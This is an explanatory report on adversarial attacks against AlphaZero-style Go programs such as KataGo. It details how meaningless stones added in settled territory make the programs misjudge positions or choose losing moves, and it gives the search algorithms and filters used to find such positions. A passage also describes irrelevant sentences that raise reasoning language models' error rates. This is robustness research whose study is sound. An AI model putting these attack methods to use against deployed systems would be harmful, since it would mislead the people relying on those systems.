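# Fooling game-playing AI by adding moves to a position: one-step and multi-step attacks

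## What do you need to know about Go, Go programs and adversarial examples?

Go is a two-player board game, and the strongest computer programs have beaten the best humans at it since 2016. Yet adding two stones that change nothing important can make such a program choose a losing move. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports such positions for four Go programs of the time, and amateur players could recognise most of the mistakes.

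One example from Lan and colleagues begins with a game that AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, played against itself. It is Black's turn, and a move at E1 (Go players name a point by its column letter and row number) would kill a group of white stones. KataGo, a free program that many strong players use for training, found that move. They then added one stone at B19, on the top edge, and another at P1, on the bottom edge. KataGo played E11 instead, which saves four black stones but gives up the much larger gain at E1.

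### The rules of Go

Go is played on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, whose 361 intersections are called points. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point, and stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing chain captures it and removes it from the board.

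Much of the skill in Go is knowing which groups of stones will survive. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe for good, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. A group that can neither form two eyes nor escape is usually dead, meaning that its owner cannot prevent its capture, though its stones are still on the board.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under Chinese rules, each side then counts its stones plus its territory, which is the empty points that only its stones surround. Japanese rules count territory and prisoners instead, and almost always produce the same winner. Human players normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The strict Tromp-Taylor rules, which AlphaGo Zero used in training, have no such step, so a dead stone counts for its owner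 until the opponent captures it.

Late in a game, most of the board is settled. A white stone deep inside Black's territory has no room to make two eyes, so it is dead and Black need not answer it. A black stone in the same place fills a point that Black already owned. Either move usually gains nothing, but a stone inside territory sometimes repairs a weakness or threatens to destroy an eye, so Lan and colleagues had a strong program check that each added stone made no real difference.

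Go forbids certain moves that would recreate an earlier arrangement of the board, so a program needs some of the game's history, as well as the current stones, to determine which moves are legal. "Position" here means the board, the player to move and the recent moves that the program receives as input, so two positions with identical stones can be different inputs.

### How an AlphaZero-style program chooses a move

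Since the 1950s, game-playing programs have combined a search that looks ahead with an evaluation that scores the positions the search reaches (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2020). DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, used neural networks for the evaluation and trained them partly on human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games it played against itself (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. KataGo uses the same design with some refinements.

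Go programs such as AlphaGo Zero are built around a single policy-value network. AlphaGo Zero's network takes 17 board-sized grids of zeros and ones as input. Eight mark the current player's stones in each of the latest eight positions, eight mark the opponent's, and the last gives the colour to move. The network outputs a policy and a value. The policy is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point and one for passing. The value estimates who will win and can be read as the current player's chance of winning.

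Training starts from a network with random settings. The program plays against itself, searching ahead before every move, and the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training then adjusts the network so that its policy comes closer to the search's choices and its value closer to the actual result of the game. The improved network makes the next round of search better, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself, playing 4.9 million of them in about three days, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

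The program looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation, or visit, at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows the most promising moves down the tree until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position once, and the search uses the result to update the average value of every move on the path. After the last simulation, the program in competitive play chooses the move with the most visits.

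What counts as "most promising" depends heavily on the network's first guess. At each step the search picks the move *a* with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c \cdot P(a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here *Q(a)* is the average value the search has found for the move so far, and *P(a)* is the move's prior probability, which is the network's policy for that move. *N(a)* counts the visits to the move, *N* counts the visits to all moves from that position, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves the search has rarely visited, but it is proportional to the prior, so it is small for a move with a tiny prior.

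An invented example shows how strong the effect is. Suppose *c* is 1 and only two moves compete. Move A has a prior of 0.6 and an average value of 0.1, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. AlphaGo Zero's search gives an untried move the value 0. After 49 simulations, all spent on A, A's score is about 0.18. If B has a prior of 0.2, its score is 1.4, so the search would have tried it much earlier. If B has a prior of 0.001, its score is only 0.007, and the search would need roughly 11,000 simulations before it tried B even once, however good B is. Lan and colleagues explain the example above in the same way. They say that after the two stones appeared, KataGo's network gave E1 such a low prior that 50 simulations were not enough to show how good the move was.

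Search still makes a program much stronger in ordinary play. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Its bare network, which played its most probable move without looking ahead, scored 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. An attack on the bare network therefore targets a much weaker player than an attack on the network with search.

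### Adversarial examples in images and text

Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example", prefers to define it as an input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". There is no standard definition, and usage has shifted over the years. In most definitions, the attacker starts from an input that the model handles correctly and changes it in a way that should not alter the right answer.

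In the best-known adversarial example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy started with a photograph that a network classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. They added a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the network then classified the image as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. To make the pattern, they computed the gradient, which shows whether slightly increasing each number in the image would raise or lower the network's error. They then changed every number by 0.007 in the direction that raised the error. That amount matched the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

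Their explanation for why such small changes are enough is that much of a neural network behaves almost linearly, multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose an image has *n* numbers and the weights have average size *m*. If each number moves by *ε*, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by *εmn*. When *n* is in the hundreds of thousands, changes too small to see add up to a large one. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions mostly cancel, so the attacker has to choose the direction of each change.

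Attacks on text can be cruder. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, added short, irrelevant remarks to the end of mathematics problems and gave them to language models trained to reason step by step. The sentence "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives" more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. They searched for such remarks on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, and then used them successfully against the stronger DeepSeek R1. The added sentence is plainly visible, but it counts as an attack because it has no bearing on the problem. A stone added in settled territory is much more like this sentence than like the pattern on the panda.

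Lan and colleagues wanted mistakes that a much weaker player could recognise, so some surprising failures are not adversarial examples in this sense. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of language models that evaluate chess positions, recalls the fourth game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had not anticipated Lee's 78th move, which commentators called brilliant. The program then made an error, and the game was its only loss of the match. Go programs also miss the best move in some famous problems, where their networks give it a prior of almost zero. Lan and colleagues exclude such cases because the positions are hard for people too.

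### Why the idea does not carry over directly to Go

Researchers usually keep an image attack fair by limiting the size of the change, so that a person sees the same picture. This doesn't work in Go, because every added stone is visible and a single stone in the wrong place can decide the game. Text attacks can partly solve the problem with synonyms, such as replacing "terrible acting" with "awful acting", which changes the meaning little, but Go moves have no synonyms. The test for Go has to be whether an added stone matters. Someone must judge the position to decide that, which is difficult when the program under attack plays better than any human judge.

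The gradient is also much less useful in Go. It might show that the network's error would grow if some point were slightly more black, but a point either holds a stone or doesn't. An attacker also can't change the 17 input grids one number at a time, because they record successive moments of the same game and have to agree with one another. The attacker therefore has to try whole moves. Lan and colleagues estimate that a position has about 150 legal moves on average, so adding one black and one white stone allows roughly 20,000 combinations per position, and a game has some 300 positions. The explanation for the panda does not transfer easily either, because it relies on a hundred thousand imperceptible changes, while this attack adds only two stones.

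A Go program can also use search to follow its network's first choice several moves ahead and find that it loses, whereas an image classifier just gives one answer. With unlimited simulations, the search would always find the best move. With a limited number, it may not correct the network's error, because the same network supplies the priors that steer the search and the values that the search averages. Experiments are needed to find out how many simulations are enough.

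### Two meanings of "multi-step"

In the Go experiments, a step is a move added to a single position. Lan and colleagues' one-step attack adds one stone and a pass, so the same player is still to move. Their two-step attack adds one black and one white stone, which also leaves the turn unchanged. The program makes only one decision, after both stones are on the board. The added stones need not be moves that a sensible opponent would play.

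Other researchers use "multi-step" for attacks that unfold over time. OpenAI's *Adversarial attacks on neural network policies* (2017) considers an attacker who makes small changes to a trained agent's raw input while the agent acts. The attacker can do this at several successive moments so that errors accumulate, or wait for the moment when one error would do the most harm. These changes affect only what the agent observes, whereas the extra stones in Lan and colleagues' positions are really on the board. In this report, "sequential attacks" means attacks that alter the agent's observations at several moments, as distinct from the two-step attack.

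The term "one-step" can also cause confusion because it has a different meaning in image research. There, as in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a one-step method computes the gradient once, like the attack on the panda, while an iterative method repeats the calculation. These steps are part of the attacker's computation, not moves in a game.

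## Which changes to a position count as a fair test?

A program makes no mistake if it changes its move because an added stone really matters. Lan and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a fair test. First, the altered position must be very close to the original. Second, the two positions must be equivalent, and a much weaker player must be able to confirm this. Third, the program under attack (the target agent) must handle the original correctly and the altered position wrongly, and the weaker player must be able to see the error.

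Lan and colleagues call this weaker player the verifier, and in their Go experiments amateurs took the role. A weaker verifier makes the attack harder because fewer positions qualify: a beginner would miss subtle errors that a professional could confirm. An amateur can't check the thousands of positions that the program searches, so the program uses numerical rules meant to pick out the ones an amateur would accept. The researchers showed a sample of these to real players afterwards.

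### Adding two moves

A position *s* has a trajectory, the list of moves that led to it: $a_0, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}$. The attacker makes the altered position *s′* by adding two more moves to the end of the list:

$$s' = a_0, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, b_0, b_1$$

Both attacks add two moves, $b_0$ and $b_1$, to the original position. One of them is a pass in the one-step attack, and neither is in the two-step attack. The distance between the original and altered positions is the number of added moves, which is two in both attacks because a pass counts as a move. Since the attacker adds moves without replacing any, two players could legally reach every altered position, even if they would have to play strangely to get there.

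The attacker adds two moves because the same player must be to move before and after. If the attacker added only a black stone on Black's turn, it would become White's turn, and the problem would change from finding Black's best move to finding White's. Giving White the turn could also reverse the result even if the added stone did nothing, because White can often save a threatened group by moving first. With two added moves, one by each side, it is Black's turn again.

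A one-step attack can add a stone of either colour. If Black is to move, the attacker adds a black stone by having Black play and White pass, or a white stone by having Black pass and White play. In the two-step attack, Black plays a stone and then White plays one.

### A strong program as examiner

Human players are too weak to determine whether two positions are equivalent, and nobody knows the true value of most positions. Lan and colleagues therefore use an examiner, a strong program whose estimates they treat as the true values.

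Their examiner is KataGo with a 40-block network (each block is a group of layers) and 800 simulations per move. KataGo was clearly the strongest of the four programs they tested. It won more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero, another of the four, when both used 800 simulations per move.

Capital letters stand for the examiner's estimates. *V(s)* is the chance that the player to move wins from position *s*, between 0 and 1, and *Q(s, a)* is that player's chance after playing move *a*. A small *v(s)* is the target agent's own estimate. Two positions count as equivalent if the same player is to move and

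$$|V(s) - V(s')| \le \eta_{\text{eq}}$$

where $\eta_{\text{eq}}$ is a tolerance that Lan and colleagues set at 0.1. If the examiner gives Black an 80% chance in the original, the altered position must come out between 70% and 90%.

This rule is loose when the game is close. A fall from 55% to 45% passes, although the favourite has changed. This looseness does little harm, because an attack counts as a success only if the target agent's error is at least five times the tolerance.

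Lan and colleagues also discard some original positions before the attack starts. They compare the examiner's estimate from its network alone with its estimate after 800 simulations, and drop any position where the two differ by more than 0.1. If looking ahead changes the estimate that much, the position is already hard, so it is poorly suited to a search for obvious mistakes.

### Giving the examiner a hint

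The examiner can also misjudge the altered position, because its search depends on a neural network too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Black has a 90% chance of winning from the original position because of one strong move. If the added stones make the examiner miss that move, it might give Black only a 30% chance in the altered position. The equivalence test would then reject the pair as though the stones had really changed the game, and the attack would discard the kind of position it was meant to find.

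To prevent this, Lan and colleagues give the examiner a hint, which is the best move it found in the original position. Call that move *h*. They play *h* on the altered board, have the examiner evaluate the result, and keep the higher of the two estimates:

$$V(s') \leftarrow \max\bigl(V(s'),\; 1 - V(T(s', h))\bigr)$$

Here *T(s′, h)* is the position after *h*. White moves next, so the examiner estimates White's chance, and subtracting it from 1 gives Black's. If the examiner gives White 12% after *h*, Black's chance is 88% and the pair passes.

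Taking the higher number makes sense because a position is worth at least as much to the player as any available move. If *h* wins, the position is winning, even if the search didn't find *h* unaided. However, this method can correct an estimate that is too low, but not one that is too high.

The hint also lets the attack work on a target as strong as the examiner, because it gives the examiner the answer to the unaltered problem, which the target lacks. Without the hint, two copies of the same program with the same number of simulations would tend to make the same mistake, and comparing them would show no error. Lan and colleagues note that the examiner could also receive other hints, such as several candidate moves or whole lines of play.

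### Why each stone must be meaningless by itself

Equal winning chances aren't enough to satisfy an amateur. In a complicated position an amateur may not know who is ahead on one board, let alone whether two boards are equally good. Amateurs are much better at recognising a wasted move. Lan and colleagues therefore require every added stone to be meaningless, which they define as having no more effect on the chance of winning than a pass:

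$$|V(s) - V(F(s, a))| \le \eta_{\text{eq}}$$

The function *F(s, a)* plays move *a* and returns the turn to the player who had it:

$$F(s, a) = \begin{cases} T(T(s, a), \text{pass}) & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to the player to move} \\ T(T(s, \text{pass}), a) & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to the opponent} \end{cases}$$

This is how the one-step attack alters a position. If a one-step alteration passes the equivalence test, the added stone is therefore meaningless by definition, and no second check is needed.

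The test excludes harmful moves as well as useful ones. A black stone that fills one of a black group's only two eyes isn't meaningless, because it can let White capture the group.

The two-step attack needs more care because two important stones can cancel out. For example, a black stone might kill a white group in one corner while a white stone kills a black group of the same size in another. The chance of winning might stay the same, so the pair would pass the equivalence test. But the game is now different, and the target agent may be right to change its move. An amateur would have to count the whole board to find out whether anything had shifted. If each stone has to be meaningless by itself, the amateur can check the stones one at a time.

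The pair must still pass the equivalence test together, because stones that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, a black group with few liberties might survive if White fills one of them or if Black fills another, but die if both are filled.

In practice, Lan and colleagues' program compares the positions one move later. It adds the stone and the pass, plays the move the examiner chose as best in the original position, and compares the result with the original after that same move. Because this hint is part of the check, the examiner doesn't have to find the best move again on the altered board.

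A move is "meaningless" if it hardly changes the chance of winning, even if it changes the score. A player who is 20 points ahead can lose two of them and still be almost certain to win, so a move worth two points may count as meaningless. In one example, the added white stone captures a black one, but White gains too little to affect the result.

### Only in settled territory

For Go, Lan and colleagues also require each new stone to be on a point that clearly belongs to one of the players. Most meaningless moves are on such points anyway, and people can usually check them faster there.

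KataGo already has an output that serves this purpose. Its network predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, as well as who will win (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). Wu added the ownership prediction to speed up training. The network can learn from a loss alone only that it misjudged something, whereas the final ownership of each point shows where on the board it was wrong.

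Lan and colleagues predict who will own each point on a scale from −1 (certainly White) to 1 (certainly Black). They allow a stone only where the prediction is below −0.8 or above 0.8. If the scale is read as Black's chance of owning the point minus White's, 0.8 means Black has a 90% chance and White 10%.

A stone in an unsettled area can affect distant parts of the board. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured such effects with the same kind of ownership map. They placed a stone on a random empty point, recorded how the predicted ownership shifted around each group and in each contested area, and repeated this many times. They used the results to measure how strongly the fates of different groups and areas depend on one another. When that dependence is strong, a single move can affect several of them at once. The dependence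 grows during the opening, peaks in the middle of the game and declines as groups become settled, so the territory rule probably leaves the attacker with more choices late in a game than early.

The restriction makes the attack slightly harder. Lan and colleagues tried the two-step policy attack, which aims to make the program choose a losing move, on KataGo's bare network with and without the restriction. The attack succeeded in every game in four collections without the restriction, and its success rate ranged from 80% to 100% with it. In these runs, dropping the restriction also meant consulting the examiner on roughly two to seven times as many positions. They attribute this to stones in settled territory being more reliably harmless, so that when the target's answer changes after such a stone, the cause is more likely to be a mistake by the target than a real change in the game.

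### What counts as going wrong

A value attack tries to make the target agent misjudge who is winning. It succeeds if

$$|v(s) - V(s)| \le \eta_{\text{correct}} \quad \text{and} \quad |v(s') - V(s')| \ge \eta_{\text{adv}}$$

The target's estimate must be within $\eta_{\text{correct}} = 0.15$ of the examiner's on the original position, and wrong by at least $\eta_{\text{adv}}$ on the altered one. Lan and colleagues set $\eta_{\text{adv}}$ to 0.5 or 0.7 in their main experiments, and to 0.9 in one extreme test of KataGo.

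Two probabilities that differ by more than 0.5 must lie on opposite sides of 50%. So even at the lowest threshold, the target and the examiner rate different players as more likely to win, unless one of them gives each player exactly 50%. At a threshold of 0.9, one gives Black at least a 90% chance of winning and the other at most 10%.

The target's own estimate may have changed by much less than this. Suppose the examiner's estimate rises from 80% to 90% while the target's falls from 65% to 40%. The two positions barely count as equivalent, and the target's estimate for the original was barely close enough to the examiner's. The target is now wrong by 50 percentage points, although its estimate has changed by only 25. Lan and colleagues say that a person can easily recognise a value error, because the target gives different estimates for two positions that should have the same one. At the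 lowest threshold, that difference can be fairly modest, as in this example. It is at least 45 points with a threshold of 0.7, and at least 65 with 0.9.

In a policy attack, a changed move doesn't prove a mistake, since a position can have several good moves. What matters is how much the new move costs. Let *a* be the target's choice on the original and *a′* its choice on the altered position. The attack must satisfy

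$$|Q(s, a) - V(s)| \le \eta_{\text{correct}} \quad \text{and} \quad |Q(s', a') - V(s')| \ge \eta_{\text{adv}}$$

The target's move in the original position must be nearly as good as the best available move, and its move in the altered position must reduce the player's winning chance by at least $\eta_{\text{adv}}$, which is 50 percentage points at its lowest setting. The player can't lose more winning chance than it has, so the policy attack skips any position where that chance is below $\eta_{\text{adv}}$.

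An amateur who sees only the new move may still be unable to tell that it loses. Lan and colleagues found that the judgement became much easier when they showed people the old move as well, and they added two more conditions so that the comparison would be reliable:

$$|Q(s', a) - V(s')| \le \eta_{\text{eq}} \quad \text{and} \quad |Q(s, a') - V(s)| \ge \eta_{\text{adv}}$$

The old move must still be good after the stones appear, and the new move, *a′*, must already have been a blunder before they appeared. The verifier then has to compare only two moves, and the same one is better on both boards. The added stones also don't excuse the target's choice of *a′*, because they didn't make it bad. The main text gives the tolerance for the old move as 0.1, but the algorithm in the appendix uses 0.15.

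Lan and colleagues tried several values for the 0.1 and 0.15 tolerances and kept the pair whose results people found easier to understand. The attacks' success rates depend on those choices. A wider tolerance for equivalence, for example, would let more altered positions qualify, but more of them would differ from the original in ways that matter.

### The E1 example, step by step

After moves at B19 and P1 are added to a position, KataGo switches from E1, which kills a white group, to E11, which saves only four black stones. Neither added move is a pass, so this is a two-step attack and it is still Black's turn. For this to be a fair test, both points have to be in settled territory, each stone has to be meaningless by itself, and the two together have to leave Black's chance of winning almost unchanged.

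The table uses invented estimates to show the arithmetic.

| Examiner's estimate of Black's chance | Original | With B19 and P1 |
|---|---|---|
| With best play | 92% | 89% |
| After E1 | 92% | 88% |
| After E11 | 25% | 22% |

The two positions are equivalent, because 92% and 89% differ by only 3 points. E1 is the best move on the original board and within 1 point of the best on the altered one. E11 loses 67 points on either board, so the attack would succeed at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

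The amateur doesn't need these estimates, only to see that killing the white group matters more than saving four black stones. In the original figure's caption, triangles mark the white group and squares mark the black stones. The main text reverses these labels, so readers can identify the stones more reliably by colour.

### Is the altered history fair?

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, object that the altered input is unrealistic. The recent moves in KataGo's input imply that it has just chosen to play badly. In the E1 example, Black seems to have placed a stone in settled territory instead of killing the white group. The one-step attack has the same problem, since the player to move has just made a meaningless move or passed.

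Wang and colleagues also argue that an attacker who could force a program's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. That is a good reason not to treat the altered positions as a practical way to beat KataGo, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't steer a program into them. The objection matters less if the aim is to test how well the program's skill generalises. Lan and colleagues argue that a person can take over a game from any legal position, and that a program that has learned Go well should be able to as well. Players also use KataGo to study human games, where the side to move has often just wasted a turn.

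The point about the history is harder to answer. The attack changes both the stones and the recent moves, so a successful attack doesn't show which change caused the network's mistake.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that it isn't obvious what robustness should mean for a Go program. Under one of their definitions, which doesn't involve altered positions, a program is "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not.

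Tseng and colleagues' definition sets a stricter standard for what counts as a failure, because the human has to avoid the mistake unaided. Lan and colleagues' verifier is shown the better move and only has to recognise the mistake. An amateur who agrees at once that E1 is better than E11 might still have missed E1 during a game.

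## How does the attack search for one stone, and then for a pair?

A fair test requires the examiner, which is slow because it runs 800 simulations per check, whereas a policy-value network alone needs only one evaluation. Lan and colleagues therefore designed their search to use the examiner as rarely as possible.

### The cost of trying everything

The simplest attack would try every alteration of every position in a game. Lan and colleagues use averages of 300 positions per game and 150 legal moves per position, so finding the meaningless moves alone takes 300 × 150 = 45,000 checks, or 36 million simulations. The attacker can add stones of either colour, so the real number is closer to twice that.

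Pairs cost far more. With 150 possible black stones and 150 possible white ones, each position has 22,500 pairs, and checking them all over a whole game would take 5.4 billion simulations. Each stone in a pair must be meaningless by itself, which shortens both lists and helps a great deal, because halving both lists leaves only a quarter of the pairs. Lan and colleagues write the cost of the two stages as

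$$O(TNM) \quad \text{and} \quad O(T\bar{N}^2M)$$

where *T* is the number of positions, *N* the number of legal moves, *N̄* the number of meaningless moves and *M* the examiner's simulations per check.

In the Go experiments, removing the stones that mattered and the original positions that were too hard to judge left about 600,000 altered positions per game. That is about 2,000 pairs for each of 300 positions, which corresponds to about 45 meaningless moves per colour (45 × 45 = 2,025). Checking all 600,000 with the examiner would still take 480 million simulations.

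A post on a Go server's forum, *KataGo speeds of different hardwares*, reports about 6,500 simulations a second on one consumer graphics card, the RTX 4070. At that speed, 480 million simulations take about 20 hours, and the 99 games in the main experiments would take 12 weeks for a single type of attack on a single program. These times are rough because the speed is for a different KataGo network from the examiner's.

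With 45 meaningless moves per colour, a position has 90 one-stone alterations and about 2,000 pairs, so the program first runs the one-step attack over the whole game. It tries pairs only if no single stone has worked at any position.

### The value attack, step by step

The two-step value attack starts at the last position of the game and does the following at each position *s*:

1. The examiner estimates the chance of winning, *V(s)*, and the target gives its own estimate, *v(s)*. If they differ by more than 0.15, the target already misjudges the original, so the program skips this position.
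2. The program lists the meaningless moves, with a separate list for each colour.
3. It takes one stone from each list and adds both to the board, which gives the altered position *s′*.
4. The target estimates *v(s′)*. If this is too close to *V(s)* for the attack to succeed, the program drops the pair and tries the next one.
5. If the pair survives, the examiner estimates *V(s′)*, and the program checks that the two positions are equivalent and that the target's error is large enough.
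6. If the pair passes, the search stops and returns *s′*. If every pair fails, the program moves to the position one move earlier.

The one-step version differs only in step 3, where the program adds one stone from either list, together with a pass.

The search stops at its first success, so it shows whether a game contains an adversarial state but not how many. It also finds late positions before early ones. The examples it collects therefore tend to come from late in the game, even if earlier positions are just as vulnerable.

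### Searching the game backwards

Most of the work in step 2 is repetitive, because neighbouring positions differ by only one stone. Lan and colleagues noticed that a move that matters at one position probably also mattered one move earlier. If a stone would gain territory now, nobody has secured that territory yet, and probably nobody had secured it a move ago either. So the program works backwards through the game and stores every move it finds that matters. At earlier positions, it can usually leave those moves off the list without another full check.

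The appendix to their paper gives a short proof. Suppose White plays a move *a* at position $s_{t-1}$, which leads to $s_t$ with Black to move. Let $s'_{t-1}$ and $s'_t$ be the same two positions with an extra black stone *b*, and let $V_B$ be Black's chance of winning. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The order of the moves makes no difference to the position.
- White's move *a* was the best one, both with and without the extra stone.
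- An extra stone never hurts its owner.

If *b* matters at $s_t$, it must raise Black's chance there, because it cannot lower it. Then

$$V_B(s'_{t-1}) = V_B(s'_t) > V_B(s_t) = V_B(s_{t-1})$$

The equality on the right holds because a player's best move doesn't change the chance of winning. The one on the left holds for the same reason, and because adding *b* and then playing *a* gives the same position as playing *a* and then adding *b*. So *b* raises Black's chance by the same amount at $s_{t-1}$, and therefore matters there too. If the increase exceeds the tolerance of 0.1 at one position, it also does at the other.

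Lan and colleagues say that the assumptions hold in most positions, but all three have exceptions.

Move order can matter because a capture may depend on which stone was played first. It can also affect the examiner's estimate when the final board is the same, since Wu lists the move history among the inputs to KataGo's network. In the proof, one version of the game ends with *a*, *b* and a pass, and the other with a pass, *b* and *a*. The network receives different inputs for the two versions and may give different estimates.

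The players in the recorded games also make mistakes. Suppose White needs to defend a group but plays elsewhere. An added white stone at the defensive point now matters because it saves the group. One move earlier, White could still have defended the group with an ordinary move, so the same stone might have made no difference to the result.

Even if *a* was the best move in the original game, the extra stone can make another move better. Suppose the added black stone lets Black kill a white group with one more move nearby. At $s_t$ it is Black's turn, so Black can kill the group. At $s_{t-1}$ it is White's turn, so White can defend the group instead of playing *a*. If *a* was worth little, White loses very little by defending, and Black gains almost nothing from the extra stone.

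The third assumption fails when, for example, a stone fills one of its own group's two eyes. This weakens the argument less, because the two equalities hold whether the stone helps or hurts. A stone that lowers Black's win rate by 20 percentage points at $s_t$ also lowers it by 20 at $s_{t-1}$, if the other two assumptions hold.

The same rule also implies that a move that is meaningless now will still be meaningless one move later, so a program could search forwards and store the meaningless moves instead. But the rule has exceptions, and a wrong entry in the forward search would add a stone that matters to the list of candidates. In the backward search, a wrong entry only makes the attack miss a candidate, so errors tend to lower the success rate rather than inflate it.

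### Rechecking the stored moves

According to the main text, a move that matters needs no further check at any earlier position. The algorithm in the appendix still makes a quick estimate at each position for every stone in settled territory, and runs the full 800 simulations only if that estimate disagrees with the stored result. Lan and colleagues don't define the quick estimate, but it is presumably the network's output with little or no search.

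| Stored as mattering? | Quick estimate | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Matters | Leaves the stone out |
| Yes | Meaningless | Runs the full check; if the stone is meaningless, deletes the entry and uses the stone |
| No | Meaningless | Uses the stone |
| No | Matters | Runs the full check; if the stone matters, stores it and leaves it out |

The recheck lets the program recover from many of the exceptions above. In the example of the undefended white group, the program first records that the defensive stone matters. One move earlier, the quick estimate should show that the stone makes little difference, and the full check can then put it back on the list.

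The third row of the table has a weakness, because the program accepts those stones on the quick estimate alone. In the one-step attack, the examiner later checks the same stone in full, so an error in the estimate does no harm. In the two-step attack, the final check covers only the pair. Two stones that each matter alone but cancel each other out could therefore pass the final check if the quick estimate was wrong about both.

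Other Go researchers also save time with quick estimates. In their study of how groups of stones depend on one another, Cerioli and colleagues used 100 simulations for the original board and only 10 for each board with a random extra stone. They averaged over many such stones, so individual errors mattered little. An attack is more exposed to errors because it looks for the few most extreme cases, and some will be extreme only because an estimate was wrong, so a full check at the end is essential. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), which builds test positions for Go players based on language models, also screens candidates with a small search and evaluates the final ones with 1,000 simulations per query.

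*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* also notes that win rates can saturate in one-sided positions, where a player who is almost certain to win stays almost certain after a good move or a poor one. Its program therefore first compares moves by their effect on the expected score. Lan and colleagues used only the chance of winning. Their search begins at the end of the game, where the winner is usually clear, so very few stones there can change that chance by more than 0.1. The store of moves that matter therefore tends to start almost empty and fill up as the search reaches positions where either side could still win.

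### Rejecting pairs without the examiner

Step 4 saves the most computation by rejecting most pairs before the examiner evaluates them. The value attack succeeds only if the target's error on the altered position is at least $\eta_{\text{adv}}$ and the examiner's estimates for the two positions differ by at most $\eta_{\text{eq}}$. Both conditions depend on *V(s′)*, which takes 800 simulations to compute.

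The triangle inequality gives a test without it. The distance from *v(s′)* to *V(s′)* can't be greater than the distance from *v(s′)* to *V(s)* plus the distance from *V(s)* to *V(s′)*. In a successful pair, *v(s′)* and *V(s′)* are at least $\eta_{\text{adv}}$ apart, while *V(s)* and *V(s′)* are at most $\eta_{\text{eq}}$ apart. The distance from *v(s′)* to *V(s)* must therefore cover the rest:

$$|v(s') - V(s)| \ge \eta_{\text{adv}} - \eta_{\text{eq}}$$

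The examiner already computed *V(s)* in step 1, so the program needs only the target's estimate for the new position. If the target is a bare network, getting that estimate takes one evaluation instead of 800. Lan and colleagues found that this filter removes more than 99% of the altered positions.

For example, with a threshold of 0.7 and a tolerance of 0.1, a pair needs a difference of at least 0.6 to pass the filter. The table shows three possible estimates from the target if the examiner gives the player to move a 95% chance of winning in the original position and would give 93% in the altered one.

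| Target's estimate *v(s′)* | Difference from *V(s)* = 0.95 | Passes the filter? | Difference from *V(s′)* = 0.93 | Attack succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | No | Not needed | No |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | Yes | 0.63 | No |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.73 | Yes |

The program drops the first pair at once. The second passes the filter but fails the full test, because the target's actual error is only 0.63. The filter can cause the examiner to run unnecessary checks, but it never discards a successful pair.

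Suppose this position has 2,025 pairs and 12 of them pass the filter. The target evaluates every pair once, and the examiner runs 800 simulations on each of those 12, for a total of 11,625 network evaluations. Sending every pair to the examiner would take 1.62 million evaluations.

At a threshold of 0.7, the value attack can't work on a close game. If the original chance is 50%, even a target estimate of 0% or 100% is only 0.5 away, so every pair fails the filter. Every pair also fails at any other original chance between 40% and 60%. The published algorithm doesn't skip these positions, so the target evaluates all their pairs even though none can pass.

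### What changes in the policy attack

The policy attack uses the same backward search and the same lists of meaningless moves, but it compares moves instead of estimates of who is winning.

The program first finds the target's move in the original position. It skips the position if that move is already a mistake, or if the player's chance of winning is below $\eta_{\text{adv}}$. The value attack can use a losing position, since the target might wrongly evaluate it as winning.

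The program then adds a pair of stones and finds the target's new move, *a′*. Before the examiner looks at the altered board, the program asks how bad *a′* would have been on the original one:

$$|Q(s, a') - V(s)| \ge \eta_{\text{adv}}$$

Here *Q(s, a′)* is the examiner's estimate of the player's chance of winning after *a′*. The full test requires *a′* to be a blunder on both boards, so checking the original board first never rules out a successful pair. This holds without the triangle inequality.

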